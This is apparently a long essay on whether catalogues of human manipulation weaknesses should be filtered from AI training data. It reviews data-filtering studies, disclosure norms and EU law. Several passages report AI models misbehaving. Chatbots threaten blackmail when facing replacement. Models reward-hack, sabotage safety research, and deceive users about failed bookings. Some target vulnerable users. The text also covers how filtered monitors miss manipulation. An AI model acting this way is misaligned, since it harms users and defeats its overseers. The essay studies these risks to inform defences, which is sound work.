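A model trained on a catalogue of manipulation vulnerabilities might retain knowledge that lets it explain deference to authority and use it when asked. It might also retain a disposition that makes it more likely to exploit deference unprompted. Most psychologists have the knowledge without the disposition, so a model might too. Removing the catalogue from the training data might prevent one and not the other.

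### A proposal to keep psychology out

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (*Noema*, November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany calls on lawmakers to ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from the data that companies use to train AI. He calls such bans "datarails", by analogy with guardrails, which restrict what a model may say. The research he would ban includes work on framing, anchoring, herd behaviour, loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain) and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Herd behaviour and time pressure are also among Stajano and Wilson's seven principles of fraud, so most public catalogues would presumably fall under the ban.

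Skladany argues that companies can't anticipate every way around a guardrail, and that checking data before training is much simpler than policing a model's answers afterwards. He would make companies document what they had excluded, open random samples of their data to inspection, and pay hackers who got a model to reveal forbidden material. Medical and public health research could have exceptions, as could specialised educational tools, provided they had no connection to other AI programs or the internet.

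His opening example doesn't support the proposed ban very well. In an experiment by Anthropic, chatbots with access to an executive's emails learned that they would be replaced later that day and that the executive was having an affair, and they often threatened to expose the affair. But blackmail doesn't require behavioural economics. Detective novels show how it works, and the ban would leave them in the training data.

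Skladany's stronger example is a hacker who got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by asking it to play a game. Skladany infers that the instructions were probably in the training data. If they had not been, the game might have produced nothing useful. Researchers have tested this idea directly, but on information about weapons rather than psychology.

### What filters have removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without material related to biological weapons. The models were small by commercial standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The strictest filter used only a list of technical terms and dropped any document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage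 of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

The researchers then asked the models about dual-use biology, as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of the test, where a model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The loss also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of biology text they had missed, and the models relearned it slowly. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

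However, the filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer in it. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who combined further training with a passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has to look the information up for the model could have used it without the model. This is reassuring about human misusers, but less so about an AI agent with a web browser, which could look up a catalogue itself during a conversation.

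Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a small language model to score each pretraining document for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on a four-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 points). The model's general abilities did not drop significantly. The researchers did not test whether further training or material in the prompt would restore the knowledge.

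Chen and colleagues also had trouble predicting which filter would work. They compared several on documents written by a language model. The most accurate was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check after a cheaper filter. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial documents.

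Skladany is right about the cost of filtering. The more elaborate of O'Brien and colleagues' filters used less than 1% as much computing power as training did. But a filter can still fail, and a company may find this out only after it has trained the model.

He also dismisses as a "smoke screen" the claim that existing models can hardly unlearn what they know about human weaknesses. Both research teams are closer to the companies' position on this. They report that methods for removing knowledge from a finished model tend to leave the knowledge recoverable or damage the model's other abilities. Retraining from the start does work, and both teams did it, but for a commercial model it means repeating most of the original computation.

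### Why psychology is harder to filter than virology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. A mutation that helps a virus spread between mammals appears in a few papers that use words rarely found elsewhere. Deference to authority, by contrast, comes up in stories about soldiers, patients, schoolchildren and junior employees, usually without the word "deference".

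A list of technical terms would work badly for filtering material about manipulation out of training data. "Anchoring" also appears in texts about ships, and rewards and punishments appear in parenting advice, dog training, criminal law and the Bible. A filter that caught all of this would probably remove far more than 8% of the documents. One that caught only academic research would miss works such as *Othello*, which shows very well how one man can ruin another by implication.

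Most people learn to manipulate without reading research papers. Children learn how to make their parents feel guilty before they can read, and a model can learn the same skill from dialogue in novels. Skladany's ban might produce a model that was never trained on descriptions of loss aversion but could still end a sales email with "don't miss out".

*Deep Ignorance* deleted whole documents, but researchers at Anthropic and Stanford have since tried deleting individual tokens, and their results are one reason to be less pessimistic. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* reports that this method removed medicine, a much broader subject than biological weapons, while preserving related abilities. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, it reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning roughly that a filtered model needs 7,000 times as much computing power to become as good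 at medicine as an unfiltered one. Token filtering could keep most of a novel and remove only the unwanted lines. Someone would still have to decide which lines of a lovers' quarrel count as psychology, which is harder than identifying medical text because medicine has a more distinctive vocabulary.

This would also complicate the enforcement Skladany envisions. If a hacker got a model to explain why so many prices end in 99, an inspector could not tell whether the company had broken the law or the model had learned this from a column about shopping.

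Even a successful filter for text about persuasion would be easier to undo than one for text about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker who wants to restore a model's knowledge of weapons may be finding good training text. The collection they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to create. Someone who wanted to restore a model's knowledge of persuasion could start with popular books on the subject.

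All of this concerns weaknesses that people have written about for centuries. A newly measured weakness, such as the hypothetical one about tired reviewers and the order of test results, would be precise, rare and probably absent from fiction, so a filter might well keep it out of a model's memory, though a model that can search the web could still find it. Filtering looks least promising for the familiar biases that Skladany lists and most promising for new findings, for which the experiments on misuse provide the least evidence.

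### Whether descriptions become habits

A model can also learn from its training text how AI systems are expected to behave. If enough documents say that AI systems manipulate people, a model playing the role of an AI system might imitate that behavior.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this at Anthropic in 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by writing a glowing product review that leaves out the reported faults. They generated two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, Anthropic's model, one in which it often hacked its rewards and one in which it never did. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

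After further training on the first set, the largest model in one series hacked its rewards in 9.1% of cases, compared with 4.7% before. The second set lowered the rate to 3.5%. For a separate model, Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. One mid-sized model did not get worse, and the researchers don't know why. Haiku also became more deceptive and more inclined to echo a user's politics once it had learned to format its answers. In one transcript, which the researchers say they slightly cherry-picked, a model's plan for a social media campaign was to pursue likes and shares by any means, including manipulative ones.

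Realistic post-training removed most of these effects. Deception returned to about its previous level, except in one version of the training, where it stayed slightly higher. Attempts to tamper with the tests that graded the model's code almost disappeared. Some smaller increases in reward hacking and political flattery persisted. Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary and note that they used an unusually large amount of text to get a clear signal.

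Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put the documents into the pretraining data. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text after filtering out about 9% of it, mostly discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

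Each model then answered thousands of questions that gave an AI assistant a choice between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the assistant's developers and users would want. The misaligned action always had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose it. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

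| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples did little harm, and only in the situations the documents described. Adding good examples helped much more than removing all discussion of AI.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But some models that got the bad examples only near the end of pretraining stayed worse. The model that had read good examples still did far better than the ordinary one, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time against 34% when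 the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

The models were small and answered two-choice questions. The researchers could train each version only once, so a six-point difference between two training runs might partly be luck. The drop from 45% to 9% is much harder to attribute to luck.

Neither experiment tested a catalogue of manipulation, and a catalogue differs from their documents in important ways, including quantity. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy launched with about 350 entries. At 300 words each, which is probably an overestimate, they come to about 140,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, some 40,000 times as many. Even the 59 million tokens that produced most of the effect in Hu and colleagues' study equal about 400 such catalogues. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text could be enough in a much larger model,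 but on present evidence a single catalogue is unlikely to change a model's character.

A whole literature might influence the behaviour of a model trained on it. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on a later Anthropic paper, quotes the researchers as seeing signs in some tests that earlier alignment papers had influenced their model's behaviour. Those papers were real publications, which the researchers had not written to produce such an effect. The quotation doesn't give the size of the influence, so it shows only that such influence is possible.

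A week after Hu and colleagues published, the Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* warned that public descriptions of how AI could cause harm may make AI systems more likely to cause it. This worry seems reasonable for essays that predict what AI systems will do, but it applies less obviously to Cialdini, who describes human manipulators such as car salespeople.

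A catalogue's effect as training data may depend on who does the manipulating in each entry. The documents in both experiments were about AI systems, whereas a list of human weaknesses, such as deference to uniforms, doesn't describe how an AI system behaves. But a catalogue for people who supervise AI will naturally use AI systems as examples, as the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy does with its fake therapist, the Evil Eve Attack. An editor could instead make the manipulator a person, or describe an AI system that sees the opportunity to manipulate someone and declines it, which is close to what the most effective documents in *Alignment Pretraining* did. Such a change would leave the entry just as useful to human readers, and a laboratory could test its effect on a small model.

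### Learning to manipulate without a catalogue

Skladany concedes that an AI system might work out human weaknesses on its own from the way people communicate. Models may not need this ability to learn those weaknesses, because developers already train them on people's reactions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this could go wrong with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. They had it talk to users simulated by language models, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained it on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process, without ever giving it a list of manipulation techniques.

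Within a few rounds the model was telling users that a failed booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error gave it bad ratings. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy setting would reward such behaviour, the model learned to identify them and treated everyone else properly. Anyone checking a random sample of those conversations would probably have missed the problem.

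The remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but didn't change its behaviour much. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but in some cases the model switched to subtler manipulation.

The simulation made targeting easier than it would be with real people, because its descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real people don't describe themselves that way. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad advice, which is a modest assumption.

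This is the best argument against expecting much from a ban on catalogues, since it shows that rewards alone can create the disposition. Skladany's own example of companion chatbots supports this. He says that their makers trained them to curry favour so that users would return. That is a complaint about what companies reward, and deleting neuroscience papers would not change those rewards. The same is true of companies that train a model specifically to persuade.

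Pretraining text may still matter, though. Before Williams and colleagues began, Llama had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary writing, which must have contained a great deal of flattery and deceit. Their training method could reinforce only what the model already wrote from time to time. So the experiment shows that a model needs no special instruction to learn manipulation, but not that a model would learn it without any examples in its pretraining data. Testing that would require giving the same rewards to a model pretrained on data with such examples filtered out.

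Later work suggests that knowledge and rewards can reinforce each other. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers trained a model on text, 1% of which described specific ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats earned rewards. The model learned to cheat and also became willing to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. The researchers suspect that it had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with being a bad AI system, so rewarding cheating also encouraged it to act like one. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the misbehavior beyond cheating.

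The documents in that experiment gave usable procedures for working exploits rather than just naming weaknesses. If manipulation behaves similarly, a catalogue would do the most harm by describing a technique that a model would rarely try by chance and that its later training happened to reward. An entry on guilt trips would not introduce such a technique, because models already write guilt trips.

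### Asking developers to leave a page out

Someone who publishes a catalogue can ask developers not to train on it, usually by including a canary string and a request to exclude any document that contains it. A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Researchers mostly use canary strings to keep test questions out of pretraining data. (Chen and colleagues' "canary model" is different. It is a model they trained on weapons text to help detect more of it.)

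A developer who wants to comply only has to search the data for the string. Outsiders can also use the string to check roughly whether a finished model was trained on the document. If the model can complete the string from the first few characters, it must have been trained on text containing it, because nobody could guess the rest. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the document, perhaps too few times to memorise the string.

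The files of BIG-bench, a large public set of tests for language models, carry a canary string, a line of random characters, yet OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake. This doesn't prove that the company ignored the string, since people may have copied the questions elsewhere without it. A canary string would protect a catalogue little better, because bloggers and forum users will probably discuss the catalogue's most interesting entries without copying the string.

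It is also hard to know what developers do with such requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had publicly mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

A canary string can also help someone who wants to train a manipulative model, because they can search for it and collect every page whose author thought it too sensitive for AI training. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem with the documents their filter caught, and out of caution did not release them. Still, a string takes almost no effort to add and gives a conscientious developer an easy way to exclude the page. It is therefore worth including on pages that few people will copy, though it can't make an unsafe page safe to publish.

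### What a filtered monitor would miss

A monitor's job is to recognise bad behaviour, but one built on a filtered model would have the same gaps as the model it watches. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably never learned the considerations behind harmful choices, because it had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations. They and O'Brien's team both cite earlier experiments in which including some toxic text in pretraining made models safer after later training, apparently because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

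Filtering may weaken a monitor less than this suggests. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which makes filtering a weak safeguard but also means a developer could give the monitor the catalogue. Guo and colleagues' short list of persuasion strategies helped a language model judge claims more than it helped people, but that model's training data had not been filtered for psychology. The biology questions that O'Brien's models answered well were easy once the models had the relevant passage, whereas recognizing a guilt trip in an unfamiliar conversation takes more than a definition.

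The developer could also train the monitor separately on unfiltered text, since a monitor has less opportunity than a chatbot to manipulate anyone, but it would then have to pay for pretraining twice. Skladany's exceptions for medicine, public health and education would raise the same problem. A specialised tool built from a model that had never learned the banned research could not draw on it, so the tool would need its own pretraining or have to be given the research in its prompt.

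Rewriting harmful text can avoid some of these problems. *Safety Pretraining* describes a method that turns unsafe web pages into safer narratives and adds examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A page of scam instructions might become a story about someone who recognises the scam halfway through. The model would still learn what false urgency looks like, but from the victim's side. Tice and colleagues likewise suggest adding good examples, putting bad ones in context and deleting only selected material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

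A broad ban would also affect ordinary users. People already paste suspicious messages into chatbots and ask whether they are genuine. A model that knew nothing about impersonation or invented deadlines would be of little use to a pensioner who received a fake tax office letter demanding payment by noon.

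## Disclosure of software flaws compared with disclosure of human weaknesses

Anyone who discovers a new human weakness has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. Computer security researchers make the same decision about every software flaw they find, because publishing a flaw helps both those who would fix it and those who would exploit it. After decades of argument, most of them publish, but only after giving the software's maker time to fix the flaw.

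### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers' usual procedure for disclosing software flaws is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes most of the steps below, and many researchers add a deadline.

1. Private report. The finder tells the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) about the flaw. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to an outside coordinator.
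2. Deadline. The finder names a date for publishing the details.
3. Patch. The vendor confirms the flaw, decides how urgent it is, and writes and tests a correction.
4. Publication. The finder and the vendor announce the flaw together with the remedy.
5. Deployment. Users install the patch, or their devices do it for them.

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google. It used to give vendors 90 days to produce a patch, then wait 30 more days before publishing the flaw so that users could install the patch. Under this *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a patch exists. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.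 Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

Project Zero (2019) argues that publishing software flaws helps defenders, even when the flaws might still be unpatched. Before the team set deadlines, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws by the deadline. Attackers often find the same flaws by themselves, so keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it seems to. Attackers also take patches apart to see what changed, which few defenders have time to do, so published details mostly help defenders catch up. A typical report covers only one of the several flaws that a working attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the others could probably have managed without the report.

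These arguments come from a team whose job is to publish flaws. Its claim that missed deadlines barely help attackers is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the record on fixes is impressive.

AI has strengthened the case against secrecy. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in half an hour, which used to take experts days.

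AI has helped less with fixing software flaws than with finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that in November 2026 a researcher at the security company VulnCheck counted 5,276 confirmed flaws in the public ledger of Anthropic's AI-assisted search, of which maintainers had fixed 217. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says he expects that maintainers under this pressure will eventually "burn out and give up". The argument for publishing flaws depends on somebody being able to fix them, which is its most doubtful premise when the flaws are human weaknesses.

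### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Both the company and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments still hold outside software, and listed the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They considered only security, not the other benefits of open science.

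One factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. They would clearly learn about deference to authority, but probably not about a weakness that shows up only in a laboratory's records, such as the hypothetical one about tired reviewers and the order of test results. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing or that the paper adds little to what is already out. Everyone in a field can say this, so they think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is awkward for catalogues, because almost any single entry seems to add little to the existing literature.

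Some defenders would also get the knowledge without publication. An AI company can study its own reviewers' mistakes and may well discover their weaknesses first, but a pensioner who receives a suspicious letter cannot run experiments on herself to find her own.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. For most software flaws, this excludes everyone who can't program. Exploiting human weaknesses takes much less skill, since anybody who can write an email can impersonate a police officer, and a chatbot can improve the email. Fewer people can exploit a weakness in how reviewers read test results, because doing so requires some control over what the reviewers see.

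Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could learn to detect it. They found that the articles their detector let through were harder to catch. Someone who knows which manipulative cues a monitor counts could similarly select messages that get past it.

Disclosure helps defenders more when it prompts many people to work on a solution. A software vendor's staff can be expected to deal with a flaw in its product, but nobody has that responsibility for the human tendency to obey. When the weakness lies in a particular procedure, however, the organisation that runs the procedure can fix it. For example, an AI laboratory told privately that its reviewers miss failed tests in long lists could change the page they use before anyone publishes the finding. Under OpenAI's proposal for handling critical software flaws,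 described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), those warned early would be chosen by their protective role, the time they need and their ability to keep a secret. The laboratory would seem to qualify on all three.

A good software patch removes a flaw completely with little inconvenience to users, whereas a cure for deference would also stop people from following a doctor's instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which nobody would want to train away.

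Physical locks are a closer comparison to human weaknesses than software is. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. He wrote that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Software researchers allow more time when repairs are hard. Project Zero waited 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic will negotiate the timetable for systems such as critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

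The last factor is how quickly a fix spreads. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, and many programs update themselves overnight. Training has to reach people one at a time, including each new employee. Its effects are mostly small even before they fade. A change to a review procedure falls in between, because one company can impose it on all its reviewers in a day, but every other company has to make its own change.

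Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They suggest this would happen more often than with software flaws, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change. Human weaknesses look worse still on most of these factors. The exception may be whether a fix exists, which depends on what one is trying to fix.

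### Changing the circumstances instead of the person

Human minds mostly can't be patched as software can, but employers and lawmakers can still make people safer. A weakness does harm only when a manipulator can reach it, and they control many of the situations in which that happens. People in security often call humans the weakest link, which easily leads to the claim that people can't be patched, but that claim is too pessimistic about safety.

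An employer could require a second reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reviewer wrongly approves 30% of manipulative requests. If two reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, only 9% get through. But colleagues who read the same message will often make the same mistake. If 20% of the messages would fool anyone, and each reviewer independently falls for one in eight of the rest, a single reviewer still approves 30% but the pair approves 21%, so most of the benefit is lost. To restore it, the second reviewer should examine the proposed action and the logs without seeing the requester's message or the first reviewer's verdict. Requiring two approvals also slows work and causes more mistaken refusals. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of honest requests, the pair refuses nearly 10%.

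A delay before approval takes effect would weaken tactics that rely on haste. European consumer law similarly gives people 14 days to cancel most online and doorstep purchases without giving a reason. This gives buyers time to reconsider, though it does not make them better at resisting a salesman. A delay does little against a fraudster who has spent weeks winning someone's trust. Real emergencies also need an exception, and manipulators will invent emergencies to use it.

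Restricting the format of messages can eliminate some manipulation. If an AI agent can only fill in a form stating the action, the systems affected and how to undo the change, it has no room to flatter the reviewer or make them feel guilty. The testing system should attach the results so that the agent cannot leave out a failure. But a form also removes room for honest explanation, which matters when a request is unusual, so it would suit routine approvals better than difficult ones.

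A catalogue entry on deference to authority, for example, can lead a company to change its procedures. An AI agent at a software company might ask for permission to alter the customer database and add, in a free-text box, that the head of security has agreed. The reviewer could phone her to check, but approving is quicker. A company that has read the entry would know to look for any step where a claim about someone important can replace a check.

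The company therefore changes the step so that the head of security records her approvals in a separate system that the agent cannot write to. The review page shows whether she has approved this exact change, and a claim of approval anywhere else does not count. If the record is missing, the system automatically sends her the request, so the reviewer does not need the courage to question it. The company then adds harmless test requests with false claims to the queue, counts how many get through, and measures how long honest requests wait.

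This closes only one route. The agent could still mislead the head of security herself or gain control of her account. Reviewers may also start to defer to her and accept everything she has approved without checking it, so her approval should not replace their own examination of the change.

The company needed only a named weakness and a sentence or two of description from the catalogue. It could also safely publish its new procedure, because an impostor who read it would learn that claiming approval doesn't work. Materials for a course on spotting false claims, by contrast, might teach an impostor how to avoid looking suspicious. Defences are much easier to publish if they still work when the attacker knows about them, and changes of procedure meet this condition more often than lessons do.

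### Who has used published knowledge

Three well-known cases suggest who might use a catalogue. They can't show how often such publications lead to harm, because they are famous for their consequences, and research that nobody misused causes no scandal.

In 1967, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs given electric shocks they could not escape often failed to escape later shocks, even when they could. This "learned helplessness" became an influential explanation of human depression. In 2002, the CIA hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who helped design its brutal interrogations of terrorism suspects. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's report, published in summary in 2014, the two psychologists had reviewed this research and theorised that a prisoner reduced to helplessness would cooperate. The committee concluded that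 the coercive techniques were not effective for getting information, but the CIA disputed this. Seligman has said he was horrified that his work might have been used this way.

A less famous publication from the same period is closer to a catalogue. In 1957, the sociologist Albert Biderman published a chart of the methods Chinese interrogators had used to obtain confessions, many of them false, from American airmen captured in Korea. He wanted to explain why the airmen had confessed. In 2008, the *New York Times* reported that military trainers had used a word-for-word copy of the chart in a 2002 class for interrogators at Guantánamo Bay.

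The people who used these publications worked for a powerful state and had professional training. Biderman's document was meant to explain abuse, and they used it 45 years after it came out. A 90-day delay in publication would have made no difference. But neither case shows that publication caused the abuse. Coercive interrogation is much older than psychology, and Mitchell and Jessen already knew its methods from military courses that prepare troops for capture. The theory of learned helplessness may also have been wrong. In 2016 Maier and Seligman themselves concluded that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged distress, and that animals learn control rather than helplessness. The research may have given the programme an appearance of science more than a technique that worked.

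Businesses can also be quick to take up research. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used data from more than 58,000 volunteers to show that a statistical model could infer private traits from the pages people had liked on Facebook. Given a Democrat and a Republican, the model could tell which was which about 85% of the time. Kosinski and his colleagues warned that companies and governments could use such predictions without people's knowledge. The following year Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, where Kosinski and Stillwell had done their research, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz and supplied it to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data covered the people who took the quiz and their friends, tens of millions of people in all.

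This makes it likely that publication spread the idea, but it doesn't show whether the idea helped anyone win votes. The company's executives admitted in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. Britain's data protection regulator examined the firm's records and reported in 2020 that its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. It also found that some staff had doubts about them. However, Kosinski and others reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to personality got more clicks and sales. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had helped decide who saw which advertisement, so the groups being compared may have differed in other ways.

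The case also includes a fix. Facebook had already announced in 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends in this way. The change made the data much harder to get, although people's personalities remained as predictable as before.

Dark patterns have the most encouraging history, largely because manipulators were already using them before anyone catalogued them. In 2010, the designer Harry Brignull started a website that named the tricks he saw on other sites, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, and published examples to shame the companies responsible. Academics built on his list. In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues grouped the tricks into five broad strategies, and in 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 instances. They also identified 22 companies that sold ready-made dark patterns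 to other businesses, which suggests that web designers didn't need Brignull's list to use them.

Lawmakers also used this work. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It mentions making a service harder to leave than to join, which closely resembles an entry on Brignull's list. The article does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer and data protection law.

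Critics, researchers and regulators used the catalogue. Some designers may have used it too, but nobody has counted them. A ban on dark patterns does not show that they have become rarer. The case also provides little evidence about newly discovered weaknesses, because Brignull described tricks that companies were already using on millions of people.

### A legal use for lists of weaknesses

Brignull's site, now called Deceptive Patterns, keeps a library of relevant laws and guidance. It includes the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers wanted to ensure that people "maintain their ability to make autonomous decisions". The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, though Radel-Cormann, of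 the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the guidelines are not binding. She also connects the bans to an older European rule against subliminal techniques in advertising, so banning a type of influence outright is not new.

Article 5 contains two bans on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". As Inside Privacy quotes it, the techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so a company can't avoid the ban simply by saying it didn't intend the distortion. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans also require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, each ban applies under the guidelines only if all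 its conditions are met.

In an example published on Mondaq, using an AI system to target people in poor areas with advertisements for predatory loans is illegal. A system that disadvantages the same people by accident, because of biased training data, does not automatically break this rule. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself.

A public catalogue could help enforce the first ban in particular, because most entries describe weaknesses that nearly everyone shares rather than weaknesses specific to people who are old, disabled or poor. Investigators could use the entries to recognise a technique and describe it consistently across cases. Because the legal test is whether behaviour was materially distorted, an entry that gives the size of an effect would be more useful as evidence than one that only names the effect. That size is still an average from an experiment, so investigators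 would also have to show what a particular system did to its users and how it harmed them.

The second ban would be little help to a tired reviewer, because fatigue isn't one of the vulnerabilities it lists. If an AI system manipulated her into approving something dangerous, a regulator would have to rely on the first ban. Neither ban is likely to deter the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, which already break laws against fraud and human trafficking. A company that sells AI products in Europe has more to lose, since it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 5.

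## Information-hazard norms and what they recommend for these catalogues

The AI Act punishes some uses of human weaknesses, but it gives no guidance on whether a researcher should publish a list of them. The most developed guidance comes from biology, where people worry that a single paper could help someone start a pandemic. Most manipulation techniques, by contrast, are common knowledge, and the harm comes from many separate frauds and bad decisions rather than one catastrophe. Advice written for dangerous viruses is therefore probably too strict for most of a catalogue, though it may suit a few entries well.

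### Four kinds of hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies dangerous information partly by how it passes from one person to another. Four of its six modes of transfer matter for catalogues.

| Type | Definition | Where it appears in a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a risk if they spread | Scripts, tested wording, records of conversations and their outcomes |
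| Idea hazard | A general idea creates a risk if it spreads, even without detailed data | The named weakness |
| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to especially potent or relevant ideas or data increases risk, even if they are already "known" | The choice, grouping and ranking of entries |
| Template hazard | Presenting a template creates a risk by allowing distinctive kinds of information transfer, such as imitation | Worked cases and portraits of manipulators |

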